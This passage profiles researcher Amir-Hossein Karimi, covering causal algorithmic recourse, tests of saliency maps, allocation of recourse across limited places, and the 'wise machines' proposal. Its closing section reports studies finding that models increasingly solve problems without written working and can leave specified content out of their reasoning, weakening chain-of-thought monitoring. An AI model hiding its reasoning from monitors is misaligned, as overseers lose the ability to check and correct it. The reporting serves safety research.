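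Karimi's causal model does not prevent this, because it describes how a person's features affect one another but not how they affect the outcome. Training a model to rely on features that people can change, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggested, could make the problem worse if those features are signs of the outcome rather than causes of it.

König and colleagues proposed two changes that fit easily into Karimi's formulation. One adds the condition that the action must improve the outcome as well as the prediction. This requires a causal equation for the outcome, and the original version assumed that the features determine the outcome perfectly. The other change requires less knowledge and limits his search to actions on causes of the outcome. The insurer could then recommend driving less, for example, but not buying a minivan.

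The same three researchers went further a year later. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, dropped the requirement that the current model accept the person, and searched for

min over *a*: cost(*a*), subject to *P*(outcome is good | do(*a*), *x*) ≥ γ.

They argued that if an action is likely to improve someone's outcome, a flaw in the model is no reason to withhold it. The person is then accepted if the model used after the action recognises real improvement. They proved that if the probability of improvement is γ, a suitable model with threshold *t* accepts the person with probability at least (γ − *t*)/(1 − *t*). For example, a 95% chance of improvement and a threshold of 0.5 give at least a 90% chance of acceptance.

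They compared the methods on four simulated or partly simulated data sets. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from education, experience and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Karimi's method and counterfactual explanations recommended only that applicants polish their GitHub profiles, for example by adding more commits. The new method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. Wherever people could easily fool the model, the older methods improved the outcome for almost nobody. Their recommendations also tended to fail when the researchers trained another, equally accurate model on the same data, while the new method's recommendations worked about as often as before.

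Karimi's framework can therefore accommodate much of the criticism. If the model is optimal, no hidden factor influences several variables, and his method is limited to acting on causes of the outcome, an action that guarantees a predicted score of 50% has at least a 50% chance of improving the outcome. The change of purpose is harder to accommodate. Karimi started from what a rejected person wants, which is usually to get the loan, the job or bail with the least effort. Real improvement takes more effort, and König and colleagues acknowledge that gaming a model may be justified if its task is morally questionable. Their method also requires even more causal knowledge than Karimi's.

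### Do explanations reflect predictions?

Engineers who work on image recognition often explain a model's decisions with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced each decision. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) used causal inference to test how closely these maps are tied to the predictions they are meant to explain. Karimi did most of this work as an intern on the Brain team at Google Research, and the five authors presented it at ICML in 2023.

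They treated the making of an explanation as a causal system. An engineer chooses training settings, such as the optimiser and the method for setting the initial weights. These settings determine the trained model, which produces a prediction for a given image. A saliency method then produces a map from the model, the image and the prediction. The settings influence both the prediction and the map, so if the map reflects the prediction, changing a setting should alter both to a similar degree.

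Testing this requires a great many models. The team used an existing collection of 30,000 small neural networks, each with three layers and 4,970 parameters, trained on four standard sets of images. The creators of the collection had chosen the settings at random, much as a clinical trial assigns treatments. For each image, Karimi and colleagues compared models that had a particular setting with models that did not. They measured the difference between two predictions, or between two maps, as

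*k*(*y*, *y*) − 2*k*(*y*, *y′*) + *k*(*y′*, *y′*),

where *k* is a score for how similar two items are. They then calculated how strongly the effects on predictions correlated with the effects on maps, separately for eight levels of model accuracy.

They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, and compared them with an "explanation" that repeats the prediction and therefore has a correlation of 1. None of the four methods came close to 1. For plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, the correlation rose with accuracy but remained moderate.

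To find out how much of the settings' influence passed through the prediction, the team shuffled the predictions among the models and recalculated the maps. Any correlation that remained could not be due to the prediction, so they subtracted it from the original figure. By this measure, the gap between the real methods and the ideal was larger in more accurate models, which companies are most likely to use. With SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence bypassed the prediction. Grad-CAM had arguably passed a well-known earlier test of whether maps from trained and untrained models look different.

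Karimi and colleagues concluded that people should look for other evidence before relying on such maps. The advice is sound, but their ideal is debatable, because two models can make the same prediction for different reasons, and a good explanation should then differ between them. So some of the influence that bypasses the prediction may be information about how the model works rather than error. Accurate models also tend to agree in their predictions, which leaves less variation for the maps to reflect. The researchers described their method of separating the two kinds of influence as an approximation and tested only one small type of network.

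### The thesis

Karimi's doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, *Advances in Algorithmic Recourse*, is dated July 2023. Its subtitle, *Ensuring Causal Consistency, Fairness, & Robustness*, refers to his work on recommending actions rather than profiles, comparing how much effort those actions require of different people, and making them robust to small errors.

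## Return to Waterloo and views on AI safety (2023 to 2026)

Karimi joined Waterloo's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering as an assistant professor on September 1, 2023. At the same time he became a faculty affiliate of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Amir-Hossein Karimi becomes Assistant Professor at University of Waterloo, Canada* (2023). He leads Waterloo's Collaborative Human-AI Reasoning Machines (CHARM) Lab. The Vector Institute lists the lab's interests as systems that can recover from or amend bad experiences caused by AI decisions, ways to check the safety, factuality and ethics of AI, and ways to combine human and machine abilities in fields such as healthcare and education.

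On September 1, 2025, he took up the O'Donovan Chair in Trustworthy AI, a five-year appointment with $100,000 a year for research. The Faculty of Engineering had turned one chair into two, according to the University of Waterloo's *New O'Donovan Chairs to lead AI research in trust and safety* (2025). Sirisha Rambhatla holds the other, in Efficient, Safe and Adaptive AI. The university also reports that Karimi teaches courses on computational intelligence and the design of intelligent systems, and that he won a teaching award in 2024.

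He had described his plans in a faculty seminar at Waterloo in April 2023, five months before he started. In the abstract, on the University of Waterloo's page *Towards Trustworthy Human-Machine Collaboration* (2023), he asked how people can overturn bad decisions made by AI, how to check that AI systems are safe, factual and ethical, and how to use the best of human and machine abilities. His answer to all three was more interaction between people and machines. He saw ChatGPT as the latest step in a development that began with the keyboard and the mouse, and called the goal "intelligence augmentation". More interaction would clearly help people contest decisions, but it would less obviously help them check safety or factuality, because a person can talk to a system at length without learning whether its answers are true.

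### Many applicants, few places

Karimi's earlier work on recourse concerned the best action for one person facing one decision-maker. But a bank that advises a thousand rejected applicants may not have a thousand loans to give. Fonseca and colleagues simulated this problem for a single provider in 2023 and found that good advice can stop working as new applicants arrive. In *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025), Khotanlou, Larson and Karimi extended the problem to many applicants and many providers, where each provider has a limited number of places.

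Suppose Ana needs a $10,000 raise to get a loan from a bank, Ben needs a $20,000 raise, and the bank can make only one more loan. It is correct to tell each of them to get the raise, but if both follow that advice, one will make the effort and still not get a loan.

Khotanlou and colleagues first calculate *cᵢⱼ*, the lowest cost at which applicant *i* could satisfy provider *j*. They turn each cost into a weight,

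*wᵢⱼ* = exp(−γ*cᵢⱼ*),

which is close to 1 for an easy action and close to 0 for a very hard one. The number γ sets how quickly the weight falls as the cost rises. A central planner then assigns applicants to providers so as to maximise the sum of the weights. Each applicant gets at most one place, and no provider takes more applicants than it has places for. The maximum is the social welfare. The individual welfare is the sum that would result if all the applicants could go to the provider that is easiest for them. The difference between the two is the welfare gap.

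If cost is the raise in tens of thousands of dollars and γ is 0.5, Ana's weight at the bank is 0.607 and Ben's is 0.368. With one place, the planner gives it to Ana, and the gap is Ben's 0.368. Now add a second bank, also with one place, which is harder for both of them:

| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $10,000 (weight 0.607) | $15,000 (weight 0.472) |
| Ben | $20,000 (weight 0.368) | $40,000 (weight 0.135) |

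If Ana goes to the first bank and Ben to the second, the weights add up to 0.74. If they swap banks, the weights add up to 0.84, so the planner chooses the swap, which requires an extra $5,000 from Ana but spares Ben $20,000. The individual welfare is 0.97, which leaves a gap of 0.13. Moving the second bank's place to the first bank would close the gap.

Khotanlou and colleagues show that, in general, some gap is unavoidable when there are fewer places than applicants, but the right distribution of places removes the gap when there are at least as many. That distribution is easy to find by ranking the applicants by their best weight, selecting from the top until the places run out, and giving each provider one place for every selected applicant who prefers it. Since real institutions can't easily move places around, the researchers also tested a version that subtracts a penalty for every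 place added to or removed from a provider.

They tested this on the Credit and COMPAS data, with 200 rejected people, 15 providers and 200 places in each case. When places were distributed unevenly at random, the best matching achieved 84.1% of the individual welfare on Credit and 83.2% on COMPAS. Moving places freely raised both figures to 100%, as the theory requires, and moving them with a penalty raised them to 94.8% and 93.1%. These results assume a planner who knows everyone's costs and can tell everyone where to go. The experiments did not measure what happens when people apply wherever they like, in which case welfare could be much lower than 84%.

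No such planner exists for bank loans, so the method better suits public programmes, such as training schemes where one agency allocates the places. The costs in the large experiments also came from a method that produces counterfactual explanations, so they leave out the causal effects at the centre of Karimi's doctoral work. The matching would work equally well with costs from a causal method.

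The choice of γ has moral consequences. Raising γ from 0.5 to 1 changes Ana's and Ben's weights, so the planner prefers to send Ana to the first bank and leave Ben to find a $40,000 raise (a total of 0.39 against 0.36). A large γ favours people who are already close to acceptance. Khotanlou and colleagues recommend plotting how γ affects the ratio of social to individual welfare and looking for the bend in the curve. This keeps the method sensitive to differences in cost, but it does not show that the resulting trade-off between Ana and Ben is fair.

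To help people who must make a large effort, they also propose raising each person's weight to a power α between 0 and 1 before adding up the weights. Because each person gets at most one place, this has the same effect as multiplying γ by α. With γ at 1, an α of 0.5 sends Ana back to the second bank. On COMPAS, lowering α from 1 to 0.01 doubled the lowest weight among people who got a place, from about 0.06 to 0.12, and reduced total welfare by only 3.4%. At the γ used in that test, this doubling means about a quarter less effort for the person with the lowest weight. The measure excludes anyone left without a place.

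As α shrinks, all the weights approach 1, so the planner places as many people as possible and then minimises their total cost, which can still leave one person with a very heavy burden. This differs from the philosopher John Rawls's principle of putting the worst-off first, which the researchers say a very small α approaches.

### A statement on existential safety

Karimi has also written about AI safety more broadly, in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology. In it he answers the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?" Existential safety usually means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Karimi wrote that the spread of automated systems has had unforeseen effects on robustness, fairness, security and privacy, which call for human oversight, and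 that he wants to build trustworthy systems for people and machines to work together. He gave algorithmic recourse as an example of relevant research.

He did not mention AI systems escaping human control, pursuing the wrong goals or causing a catastrophe. Human oversight matters for those dangers too, but recourse does little to address them. Recourse helps a person after a bad decision, but only if an institution is still able and willing to change that decision, and no such institution would remain after an existential catastrophe.

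### Wise machines

Karimi and ten co-authors addressed misaligned goals in the 2024 preprint *Imagining and building wise machines*. They argued that AI systems fail in several important ways because they lack wisdom, and published a revised version under the same title in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. The Waterloo psychologists Samuel Johnson and Igor Grossmann led the opinion article. The other authors include Schölkopf, Larson and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern neural network research. They present their views jointly, so none of the arguments can be credited to Karimi alone.

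They define wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, meaning those that calculation cannot settle. A problem can be intractable because the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, the situation is unlike anything seen before, or the best answer would take too long to compute.

People handle such problems with object-level strategies, which suggest what to do. These include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation might unfold, and formal tools such as a medical risk score. But the strategies often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice at times. A wise person therefore also needs metacognition, or thinking about thinking, to gather the information each strategy requires, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result makes sense.

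The kind they consider most important is perspectival metacognition, which means managing one's own reasoning by recognising its limits and weighing several points of view. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist realises she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether his experience applies to this unusual case, and accepts his view. An expert with the same medical knowledge who never doubted her first diagnosis might have harmed the patient.

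Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that language models have some metacognition. For example, models can sort mathematical problems by the method needed to solve them, and can often tell whether a step was right on easier problems. But the studies the team cites, mostly from 2024 and 2025, also found that models made up answers to questions they couldn't answer and misjudged the strength of their evidence. The team suggests that better metacognition would make AI more reliable in new situations, easier to understand, better at cooperating, and safer.

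They doubt that ordinary training will be enough, because it usually rewards a model's output, and a model can produce the right output for the wrong reasons. One proposal is to train a model first to recognise when a situation calls for a trait such as humility, and then to act accordingly. Another is to have it state both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only if both are right. If training fails, they suggest redesigning the system so that it pauses when its confidence falls below a threshold, tracks how reliable its sources have been, or uses a separate module to check its reasoning for contradictions.

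The team would base its tests on the dilemmas psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Because models may have seen the published versions in training, researchers would write new ones, including some that an AI agent might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Human experts would score the reasoning against criteria fixed in advance, and other models could take over the scoring if their scores agreed with the experts'. The team recommends introducing such systems slowly even after they pass, since no test can fully replace real-world experience.

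### Does wisdom avoid the choice of values?

The article defines AI alignment as making AI systems pursue the goals that their human users intend. Johnson and colleagues ask, "Who should we align AI to?" People disagree about whether a chatbot should only be accurate or should also avoid reinforcing harmful stereotypes, and whether happiness matters more than liberty. Even if everyone agreed, building today's values into AI could hold back moral progress. These objections apply more to aligning AI with humanity's values than to alignment as the article defines it, because under that definition users supply the goals. The hard cases are then those where users want something that harms or offends other people.

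The team proposes aligning AI with good strategies for reasoning instead of the "right" values. One such strategy is a bias toward inaction, in which the system does not take an action that risks harm according to any one of several conflicting human norms. The team also thinks AI systems should join institutions such as governments and markets, which already help people with different interests live together, as a new type of agent. People and machines would then keep revising their values together, adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until the two are consistent.

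The published version is more cautious about alignment than the preprint. In the preprint's abstract, Johnson and colleagues called wise AI "an alternative to aligning AI with specific human values". They dropped this phrase from the published abstract, which lists fewer misaligned goals as one of the benefits of wisdom. In the main text, they suspect that achieving the aims of alignment may require AI that deals wisely with people, "in addition to or perhaps instead of alignment".

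The caution is justified, because wise reasoning still requires choosing values. Suppose a terminally ill patient asks an AI system about assisted dying in a country where it is legal. Answering risks harm under one norm, and refusing to answer risks harm under another. A system biased toward inaction will stay silent, which lets the first norm override the second and assumes that silence is the safer mistake. Someone also has to decide which norms count and how much risk is too much. Learning about the different points of view, as the team recommends, would help the system notice the conflict but not settle it. The tests involve similar choices, since someone must pick the experts who decide what counts as wise.

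The proposal still has an advantage over a fixed list of values. People who disagree about the right outcome can often agree on a fair way to decide, as they do with courts and elections, and a system that considers several views is less likely to impose the values of one group or generation. Developers would still have to make some decisions in advance, but fewer than with a fixed list.

It is also uncertain whether a wise machine would be good. Johnson and colleagues point to evidence that people with wise metacognition care more about the common good, and suggest that the same might be true of AI. But they also note that shame, guilt and concern for reputation help people cooperate, and that AI may not share human emotions. Without these, a system skilled at seeing other people's points of view could just as well use that skill to manipulate them. The team lists the misuse of wise AI as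 an open question, but argues that trying to build it is clearly better than continuing to make AI more capable without making it wiser.

### Can a model's account of its reasoning be trusted?

Part of the team's reassurance was that AI would remain a tool, at least in the medium term, and would not act autonomously. That is already out of date. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2 by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that companies increasingly deploy AI as agents that work through long tasks with growing autonomy. The people responsible for such agents need to know how they reach their decisions, and the main way to find out is to read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

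The wise machines proposals depend heavily on this kind of text. A model that must state its strategy to earn a reward could learn to write "I may be wrong here" whenever trainers favour it, without becoming less confident. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, citing research in which models' explanations did not match their actual reasoning. They also mention a theory that people, too, mostly invent their reasons afterwards. If this theory is right, they write, the best one can hope for from AI is more useful reconstructions. Karimi's earlier study of saliency maps found that explanations of image models can be only loosely tied to the models' predictions.

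Bengio was also one of many co-authors of *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which described reading models' reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to catch intended misbehaviour, and one that changes in how companies build models could stop from working. Some evidence was still reassuring in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote while reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide anything.

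By the end of the year the evidence was more worrying. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the British institute's post, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised two of the tests in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In one, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. In the other, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

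The two results weaken the case for judging wisdom by what a model writes, because a model could choose its strategy without writing anything about it and then produce whatever account the examiners want. They don't prove that models' written reasoning is usually false. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write down honestly how it solved it. The institute also tested control over the text only under explicit instructions, so it didn't measure how often models leave things out unprompted.

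Training could make this worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can increase the model's control over its written reasoning. Rewarding a model for naming the right strategy would be reinforcement learning.

Examiners can rely less on the model's account if they change the situation and watch what the model does. Karimi took a similar approach with saliency maps, comparing how the same change in training affected predictions and explanations. A model that keeps track of the information it has should become less confident, or ask for help, when someone removes a fact it needs, whatever it writes about humility. Researchers already test whether models' confidence matches their accuracy, but Johnson and colleagues point out that those tests mostly use well-defined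 laboratory tasks with a correct answer, and that wisdom matters most for problems that don't have one.
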